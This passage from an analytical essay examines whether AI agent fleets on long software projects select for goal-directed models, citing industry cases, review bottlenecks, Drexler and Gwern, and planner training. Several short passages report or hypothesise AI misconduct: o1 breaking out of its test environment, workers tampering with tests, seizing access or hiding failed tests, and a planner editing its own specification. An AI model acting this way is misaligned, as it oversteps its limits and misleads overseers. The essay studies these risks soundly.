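AMD's result covers many small jobs. The *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, citing IEEE Spectrum, reports that agents resolved 6% of the issues reported in one AMD product, Radeon Software eXperience, in October 2025 and 75% in June 2026. AMD refined the objectives it gave the agents and built a process for learning from their failures, without retraining any models. The agents included Codex, Claude Code and AMD's own multi-agent systems.

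A list of bug reports divides the work into separate tasks. An agent can fix one bug without knowing about the last, and the list shows which bugs remain. The 75% figure is therefore good evidence that short-lived agents can take over a large part of software maintenance, but weak evidence about projects whose parts constrain one another. It would be stronger evidence if AMD had published how hard the issues were and how many came back after an agent had closed them.

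In AMD's *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* (2026), the company's chief technology officer describes agents that plan, write and test code while people provide "the goals, context and judgment". The article also announces that Anthropic plans to install up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips and that AMD will adopt Claude across its engineering teams. AMD gains if other companies run many agents, since it sells the processors they run on.

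Cognition's growth figures are for its own engineers' use of Devin, not its customers'. According to Latent Space, Devin's share of commits to Cognition's code rose from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March. Yan says that merged pull requests from Devin grew sevenfold in two or three months, while the number of engineers grew by about 10%.

The two figures together imply less extra output than either does alone. Suppose that they cover the same period and that Devin's commits also grew sevenfold. For every 100 commits in January, Devin made 16 and people or other tools made 84. In March, Devin would have made 112, which is 80% of 140, leaving 28 for everyone else. Total commits would have risen by 40%, and Devin would have replaced two-thirds of everyone else's commits. This is only a rough check, because pull requests vary in how many commits they contain, but it suggests that much of Devin's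 growth came from writing code that others used to write.

In most of this work, a person appears to keep track of the goal. Cole Murray, the other guest in the interview, says that since December 2025 agents have been able to go from a specification to a finished pull request if the specification is good enough. For larger jobs, one Devin divides the work among others. Cognition is also trying out a Devin as a permanent product manager for one area. It keeps a file of the most important problems and who is responsible for them, and it may remind people of their tasks or create new ones for people and other Devins. This Devin uses the file to keep track of the goal, and its job has no end date.

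### Migrations with one agent and with hundreds

Other companies have reported migrations with very different numbers of agents. Anthropic describes two of its own, one that moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, and one that turned a Python program into TypeScript. Airbnb's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes a simple loop that ran a model on one file at a time and retried after each error. By contrast, *Running a Codex Agent for 42h* describes how a developer left a single agent to restructure an application.

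| Project | Agents | Time | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's 3,500 test files | A script that calls a model for each file | Six weeks | Automatic validation, with up to ten or so attempts for most files |
| Bun, from Zig to Rust | 64 in parallel | Under two weeks | Bun's existing tests |
| Python program, to 165,000 lines of TypeScript | Hundreds | One weekend | Eight checkpoints, three rounds of critical review, and a comparison of every command's output with the original's |
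| Application in *Running a Codex Agent for 42h* | One | 42 hours | Strong existing tests and a written blueprint |

The number of agents ranges from one to hundreds, but every project started with working software and a way to compare the new version with it. The old version served as much of the specification. The developer who used one agent also spent about a day working with agents to write documents that specified the target design, the boundaries between parts and the rules for the migration. These projects fit the third view better than the other two, though they differ too much in size for the table to show which arrangement is fastest.

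Progress on such work can be uneven. In Airbnb's migration, Gergely recounts, the first 75% of the files took four hours. Another four days of improving the loop brought the total to 97%, and engineers needed a further week for the last 3%, about a hundred files, even with drafts from the model. Airbnb split the work by file, but the harder files needed a lot of shared background, and by the end its prompts were 40,000 to 100,000 tokens long and included as many as 50 related files.

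Accounts differ on how finished these projects are. Anthropic reports that the Rust version of Bun passed all existing tests before the merge, and that its engineers fixed all 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) that turned up afterwards. Code with Andrea, a developer's website, puts the cost at the equivalent of $165,000 and adds that the rewrite was not yet "done". Partly for that reason, the site's author decided to oversee every issue and pull request in a smaller migration instead of letting many agents run unchecked.

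### Review as the limit

Starting more agents is much easier than checking more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

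It is less clear how much of this increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with other developers' output in the same month, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase happened across the whole company at once, so the comparison can't show whether AI caused it, and the effect of AI is somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company also spent far more on Claude Code per pull request, as monthly spending per developer rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times.

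Reviewers couldn't keep up. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were working, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also grew, the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

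The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't rule out slower damage, because people revert a change when it visibly breaks something. They are less likely to revert a tenth version of the same button, which is the kind of problem that ended Cognition's experiment with unreviewed code after two weeks. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

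A simple formula shows how review limits the size of a fleet. Let R be the number of changes that one person can review carefully in a day, a the number that each agent produces in a day, and h the share that a person reviews carefully. One reviewer can then keep up with at most

n = R / (a × h)

agents. An engineer who can review 12 changes a day can keep up with four agents that each produce three, if every change gets a careful look. If only a fifth of the changes do, the same engineer can keep up with twenty agents. A company can therefore run a larger fleet if it assigns more reviewers or trusts tests and automated reviewers with more of the work. The company in the study did some of both, but relied mostly on automation.

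The need for review takes away much of a fleet's advantage in speed. It doesn't suggest that fleets write worse software, because the same code from one agent would need just as much review. In the billing migration, a hundred workers could finish a hundred independent tasks in three hours, but if each change takes an hour to review, one engineer needs two and a half working weeks to review them all. A single agent that took two weeks over the same tasks would hardly delay the result, because the engineer could review each change while the agent worked on the next. A fleet helps more if the company can find ten reviewers or replace them with a test, as in the Fermat proof, where Lean checked every step.

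Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap later in the process, with AI raising coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before. Review could explain part of the gap, but so could testing, larger releases, or time spent deciding what customers want.

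These studies cover AI-assisted programming in general and don't compare fleets with single agents. The logs that He and colleagues used record how heavily each developer used AI, not how many agents ran at once or for how long, so a developer with one busy agent could look the same as a developer with ten. The study also found a gain of 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, not clearly different from zero, in older ones. This could mean agents do worse where years of work have tied a program's parts closely together. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

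### Which projects companies write about

Nearly all the detailed cases come from companies with a reason to promote AI agents. OpenAI published the Asana story on a page for prospective customers, and Asana wrote its account as part of a partnership with OpenAI. Anthropic and Cognition sell the agents in their examples. Ubilla told Gergely that Asana's team chose its project to prove that language models speed up migrations, and that a low-priority migration nobody would otherwise have finished for years was the perfect candidate.

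Even completely honest reports would give a distorted picture if companies mostly published their successes. Suppose that half of all long projects divide easily, that fleets succeed on 90% of those and on 20% of the others, and that companies write about every success and no failure. The share of published cases that divide easily is then

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

Half of long projects suit a fleet, but someone who read only these cases would conclude that four out of five do. Companies probably also try the easily divided projects first, which would raise the published share further.

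Many of the published cases are also migrations, where engineers can check the new system against the old one. Gergely notes that engineers planned all the migrations he discusses, designed ways to check the results and stayed involved throughout. Engineers building a new product may change their minds about it halfway through. The stories about single agents have the same bias, because developers have less reason to write about an agent that went astray in the third hour than about one that kept going for 42 hours.

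## What each arrangement rewards in the models

The argument that long projects lead to coherent AI systems depends on its second step, that a long project needs a system that holds the goal throughout. If a fleet's planner and files can hold the goal, whether the market still favours goal-directed models depends on which behaviour is rewarded in each role. Buyers reward a model by paying for it, and developers reward it more directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, software or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

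### What workers and planners have to do well

A good worker finishes its task, stops, and reports accurately what it did. In the hypothetical billing migration, a worker that has converted its table gains nothing by thinking about the other ninety-nine. If it goes on to tidy the invoice template, it may overwrite another worker's changes. The planner usually sees only the report, so a worker that leaves out a failed test can mislead the planner and affect the whole project.

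A planner has to keep to the project's aim for much longer than a worker does, revise the plan when a worker reports something unexpected, and decide when the project is finished. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes this job mathematically. At each turn, the planner either stops or calls a worker and chooses which earlier results to show it. Each call carries a penalty, the number of calls is limited, and the planner receives a score only after it stops. The reward for the planner's first decision therefore depends on the state of the whole project at the end.

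But the planner earns that reward for whichever goal it has just received. It might plan a billing migration today and a browser tomorrow, and its score would suffer if it were still pursuing the migration while planning the browser. Training on many different projects should favour models that hold an assigned goal until the work is done and then drop it, which is less worrying than a model having a permanent goal of its own. Some of the worry remains because the score is the only thing all the projects share. A model could learn to satisfy the judge rather than finish the project, and the two differ whenever the judge makes mistakes.

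A fleet needs far fewer planners than workers, but buyers may still spend more on planning. In Cursor's SQLite run with a strong planner and cheap workers, the workers accounted for only 31% of the cost.

### Drexler's services and Gwern's agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a collection of bounded AI services could do anything a single powerful agent could. People want AI for particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and none of these needs every ability at once. When they want something new, they can use a service that develops new services, so the collection can become as general as any agent although no part of it has a general goal. AI research can also be one of the services, so AI can keep improving without an agent that rewrites itself. Drexler concludes that there is no compelling practical reason to build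 a single powerful agent with a general goal, which he considers riskier.

Drexler also denies that high intelligence implies broad goals. A system that acts only once trivially meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for rational choice, because a single choice can't conflict with any other. A translation program can draw on vast knowledge and still aim only to translate the text it is given. A group of rational agents also doesn't have to behave like one larger agent. There is no standard way to combine their utility functions, and engineers can have some agents compete with or criticise others.

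Drexler also expected strong optimisation for a bounded task to remove abilities that the task doesn't need, much as a race car's designers leave out passenger space to make it faster. Unneeded abilities would still use computing power.

The approach is meant to cover even broad aims, such as curing cancer. In a scenario that Drexler quotes, a superintelligent agent with that goal might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler would instead have separate systems develop techniques, run experiments and compare proposals, while people oversee the funding and the clinical trials. People could keep making the strategic decisions without falling behind, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. Drexler makes an exception for fast, tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, where competition favours handing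 control to AI.

The best-known argument on the other side is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. It answers Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", which would work like Google Maps by calculating the best option, displaying it and leaving the action to a person. Gwern first argues that people are too slow. If a human check takes up half of a trading program's decision time, then by Amdahl's law, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall speed. Gwern also argues that customers want the result more than they want advice about it.

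Gwern's second argument is that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. A system does better if it can choose which part of its input to examine, how long to compute, and which data to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by imitating human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can do anything a tool can by taking no other actions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and leaves out the damage an agent may do while learning.

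These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Drexler's services are allowed to act, so Gwern's case for acting over advising doesn't count against them. Gwern's case also doesn't depend on how long a goal lasts. A coding worker that chooses which files to open and which tests to run is an agent in Gwern's sense, even if it exists for only three hours. The economic pressure Gwern describes is to let AI systems act, which a fleet of short-lived workers can do.

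Current fleets of agents support parts of both Drexler's and Gwern's arguments. Drexler pointed out that a component can't use or pass on information it doesn't have, and Cursor and Cognition both apply this by giving workers and reviewers only the information their task needs. Reviewers that criticise another agent's code are the adversarial services Drexler described. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people still make most decisions about what to do. Gwern was right that customers wouldn't settle for suggestions, since coding agents now edit and run code themselves. Gwern was also right that human checking would become the slow step. Gwern expected learned decisions to replace hand-written rules too, and this is now happening in how work is divided among agents.

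### One model in every role

Drexler's picture fits current AI worst on specialisation. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from 2023, says the 2019 report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Developers instead came to rely on foundation models, large general models that they adapt to many uses. One reader who commented on the essay went further and saw a trend towards "one huge system that acts as a unified entity". Drexler's own update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, accounts for large language models but still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

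Drexler's update may describe well how a fleet is organised, but it doesn't establish what the models in the fleet are like. A worker is usually a general model with narrow instructions. It doesn't use its other abilities, but optimisation hasn't removed them. The worker that converts one billing table could also plan the migration if it were prompted to.

This is a serious objection to the fleet view. Suppose that 99% of the agents in use do small tasks, but developers choose and train the underlying model mostly for how well it plans. Every worker then runs on a model shaped mostly for planning. A worker's instructions may keep the planner's habits from showing, but we can't assume they always will. Practice at finishing and stopping also shapes the model that plans. The objection is weaker where buyers use different models for different roles, as Cursor does when it pairs a strong planner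 with Composer, its own cheap model.

### Training a model to direct copies of itself

Developers have begun to train planning directly. The clearest public example is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which learns to divide a task, create workers for the parts and combine their results (*Kimi K2.5* technical report, 2026). According to Kimi's announcement, the model can use up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps, with no roles defined in advance.

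During this training, Moonshot updates only the planner. The workers are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training treats their answers as information from the planner's environment, much like search results. Moonshot chose this because the final answer can be right despite a bad worker report or wrong despite several good ones, which makes it a poor measure of any one worker. To save computing power, Moonshot starts with small models as workers and moves to larger ones later.

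The planner's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (starting workers) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first part counters what Moonshot calls "serial collapse", in which the planner falls back on doing everything itself. Rewarding a model for starting workers can encourage it to start useless ones, so the second part rewards subtasks that workers complete. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the planner is rewarded only for the final result.

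Moonshot also limits the length of each attempt, counted in "critical steps". At each stage, the count includes the planner's own steps and those of the slowest worker:

critical steps = Σ (planner's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

Suppose the planner takes one step to start three workers, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 critical steps, although the agents took 63 in total. If the planner divides the same work into 20, 20 and 22 steps, the stage counts as only 23. The planner therefore gains by dividing the work evenly, but not by adding workers that don't shorten the longest branch.

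On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Moonshot had chosen training tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources. The growing use of parallel workers during training is therefore expected, and it doesn't show that a model left to choose would divide most kinds of work.

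According to *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6, can direct up to 300 workers over 4,000 steps and reassigns work when an agent fails or stalls, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed how the training changed. The May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found that Kimi K2.5 was the only industrial system in its sample whose developer had explicitly described training the planner this way. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of this training the largest American laboratories do.

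*E³-Orch* (2026) trains a planner that sets milestones, assigns work and revises the plan as results come in. *DynaFlow* (2026) trains a planner to imitate the opening plans from a stronger model's successful attempts. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called LEAD-RL to train one model as planner and worker at the same time.

| System | Roles that training changes | What the training favours |
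|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Planner | At first, starting workers and finishing subtasks as well as a good result; by the end, only a good result |
| E³-Orch | Planner | Good results, low cost, and complete plans that agents can carry out |
| DynaFlow | Planner | A first plan like those that led to correct answers |
| LEAD-RL | Planner and workers, which share one model | A correct final answer, with each worker's credit adjusted for the quality of its report |

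All four train a model to plan, but they differ in how much they reward persistence. DynaFlow's planner learns mainly from its first turn, so training has little direct effect on whether it keeps to an aim later. Kimi K2.5 and E³-Orch reward the planner for the outcome of a whole series of decisions, but even these attempts last thousands of steps at most, which is short compared with a two-week project. *SwarmBench* (2026) also gives developers a way to compete on how well their models direct workers that they create during the task, each with its own role, tools and underlying model.

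LEAD-RL gives the best evidence on whether training for one role affects performance in another. Wu and colleagues tested the open model Ling-3-Flash on BrowseComp's web-search questions before and after training it for teamwork. The share it answered correctly rose from 58.0% to 73.5% with a swarm and from 59.0% to 66.5% alone, so the training also made it a better single agent.

The model had also practised searching as a worker, which alone could explain why it got better at searching by itself. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a planner's persistence carries over to the workers. Wu and colleagues had first trained the model on examples, which brought the swarm to 72.5% accuracy. Reinforcement learning then added only about one percentage point, but it cut the number of critical steps per question from 403 to 244.

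When Wu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the planner alone, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.4%. They suggest this may be because the planner is trained with frozen workers but then used with workers that are copies of the newly trained model. If so, developers who want one model for both roles will have to train both together, and that training will, by design, select for planning in the workers too.

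How developers reward the workers in joint training makes a difference as well. The simplest method gives every worker the same credit as the team. Let A be how much better one attempt did than the average of four attempts at the same question. LEAD-RL has another model judge each worker's report, and then gives the worker credit as follows, before scaling it for the number of workers:

- helpful report: A if the attempt did better than average, otherwise 0
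- neutral report: A
- harmful report: A if the attempt did worse than average, otherwise 0

LEAD-RL thus doesn't penalize a worker for a good report when the team fails, or reward a worker for a misleading one when the team succeeds. When every worker received the team's credit, the share of helpful reports fell from 27% to 21% during training. With LEAD-RL it rose to 32%, and harmful reports fell from 13% to 10%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward LEAD-RL, because its training used the same kind of judgment that produced these percentages. Still, it gives developers a practical reason to reward workers for their own small task, as the fleet view predicts. The team's result still matters, since a helpful report earns credit only when the attempt goes well.

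### Long runs as a selling point

Developers who use fleets of agents still want models that can work alone for a long time. Anthropic advertises a customer's eight-hour overnight run with Fable 5, and METR's time horizon has become a standard way to compare models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that labs are making AI more agentic because users want it. It also claims that models tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

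The page offers examples for the second claim but no measurements. In one, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This example is a problem for both sides because the task was bounded. It shows that a small task can reward a model for going beyond its limits, but not that o1 had a lasting goal. If a worker's score depends only on whether a test passes, the worker can raise its score by tampering with the test or taking access it shouldn't have. The fleet view is reassuring only if developers also penalise workers for doing this.

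### Do errors become less consistent on long runs?

A model that can keep working for hours may still not pursue anything consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested part of this question by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and measuring how far their mistakes repeated themselves. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

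Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

A model that always chooses the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. The figure is 1 for a model whose answers are right on average and whose errors come entirely from scatter around that average. One would expect the first pattern from a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal, while the second looks more like an accident.

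Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Difficulty could explain this, since hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

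Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, consistency rose with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or fell, though that trend is noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

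Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This counts against the idea that long runs by themselves make a model coherent. But their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so it can rise even when both fall. Suppose a model's error is 0.40, half of it variance, and its successor's error is 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%, although variance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.08 and bias from 0.20 to 0.02.

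The measure also compares separate attempts, so it can miss coherence within one attempt. A model that picked a different wrong goal each time and then pursued it for a week would score as very incoherent. The tested models are from 2025, and the tasks were far shorter than a week. Hägele and colleagues also used tasks where they believed the training goal matched what people intended. They warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models improve.

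Averaging several attempts changes the picture. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, with E attempts in a group,

error = bias² + variance / E

If bias² is 0.10 and variance is 0.30, a single attempt has an error of 0.40, and 75% of that is variance. Averaging ten attempts reduces the error to 0.13, of which 23% is variance. The rest comes from bias, which averaging doesn't reduce because it is the same in every attempt.

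A fleet that votes on answers or tests several attempts can therefore be much more consistent than any agent in it. But it can also be consistently wrong, because copies of one model share its biases and adding more copies doesn't correct them. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impossible when a system acts in the world, because it can't go back and try again. For example, a planner can't take back an invoice that has already gone to a customer. Software is partly an exception, since a planner can give five workers separate copies of the code and throw four of them away.

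### Coherent fleets of indifferent workers

A system can stay coherent throughout a long project even if none of its models does. Suppose that no worker in the billing migration has any goal beyond its own three-hour task. Every night, a program calculates all the invoices with both the old and the new system and lists the differences. Every morning, a new planner reads the specification and the list, and assigns each difference to a new worker.

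This fleet is hard to divert from its task. If a worker makes a mistake, the mistake appears on the next list and another worker fixes it. If half the workers crash, the planner gives their tasks to others. If a database update changes a thousand invoices, the fleet changes them back. For two weeks, the system acts as if its goal were to keep every invoice the same. That makes it coherent in the decision-theory sense, although no model in it has held that goal for more than a day.

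Such a system can also pursue the wrong goal. If the old program overcharges some customers, the fleet will reproduce the overcharge. If one worker corrects it, the nightly list will lead another to put it back. The company can fix this by changing the specification and the test, and no worker has a reason to prevent that. The planner might have a reason if its developer trained it to maximise a score for the finished project and it could edit the specification. Where the goal is kept therefore matters for safety mainly in combination with who can change it.

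Competent workers can also make an incoherent system. Suppose the company has no planner, and workers work on whichever test is failing. One test requires the billing run to finish within an hour, and another requires every tax rate to be less than a minute old. On Monday, a worker speeds up the run by storing copies of the tax rates. On Tuesday, another worker finds an outdated rate and removes the copies. The run is slow again, so on Wednesday a third worker restores the copies.

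Each worker has done its own task correctly, but together they keep undoing each other's changes, like a person with circular preferences who pays for every swap. At $10 a session, the average in Carlini's compiler project, two weeks of daily reversals would cost $140 and leave the code as it was. A planner that saw both tests could end the cycle by having a worker refresh the copies every thirty seconds. Drexler expected "unintended, perverse interactions" among services to be routine, and thought the possibility that agent-like behaviour might emerge from them should be studied further.

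More coherent models wouldn't necessarily help. If the company had two planners, one aiming for speed and the other for up-to-date tax rates, each might pursue its goal consistently for months and keep undoing the other's work. Buyers of long projects pay for coherence in the whole system, and they pay for coherent models only where those provide it more cheaply or reliably than tests, written specifications and planners that start afresh.

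### Telling the two kinds of selection apart

A training experiment could show whether selection for planning changes how workers behave. Researchers would give two copies of one model the same amount of further training. One copy would practise only bounded tasks, each scored separately, while the other would direct long projects scored at the end. Both would then serve as workers with identical instructions. In one test, the worker would discover that a colleague's change will delay the migration, and it would have the access needed to undo the change without permission. If the copy trained on long projects interfered more often, habits learned in planning would have carried over to the worker role. If both copies reported the problem and stopped, the instructions would have been enough to keep those habits in check. LEAD-RL shows that skill can improve across roles, but Wu and colleagues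 didn't test for this kind of overreach.

Another experiment would test whether a project's goal is maintained by its files and checks or by the agent working on it. Halfway through, researchers would replace the model with a different one of similar ability and keep the files. If the project continued towards the same result, that would suggest the files and checks maintain the goal. Researchers would also try keeping the agent and its transcript but changing the specification. If the agent read the new version and kept working towards the old one, that would suggest the agent maintains the goal itself. The result might differ between an agent that has worked for an hour and one that has worked for two weeks, which would be direct evidence about whether long runs are riskier.

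The method of Hägele and colleagues would also work on whole projects. Thirty attempts at the same project would cost about $40,000 at the price of Cursor's cheaper SQLite run. Researchers could vary the planner's model while keeping the workers the same, then do the reverse. If the mistakes that recur in every attempt change with the planner, the choice of planner largely determines what the fleet pursues, but if they change with the workers, the workers' training matters more than the division of roles suggests.

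Developers already have some of the answer in their training records. They could publish how much of their reinforcement learning rewards whole projects rather than single tasks, how long the longest attempts last, and whether the same weights serve as planner and worker. Sales data would also help. If buyers increasingly pair an expensive planner with cheap workers that were never trained as planners, the market is selecting for the two abilities separately. If they keep buying one model for every role, even a fleet made almost entirely of short-lived workers will have whatever its developer had to train into the planner.
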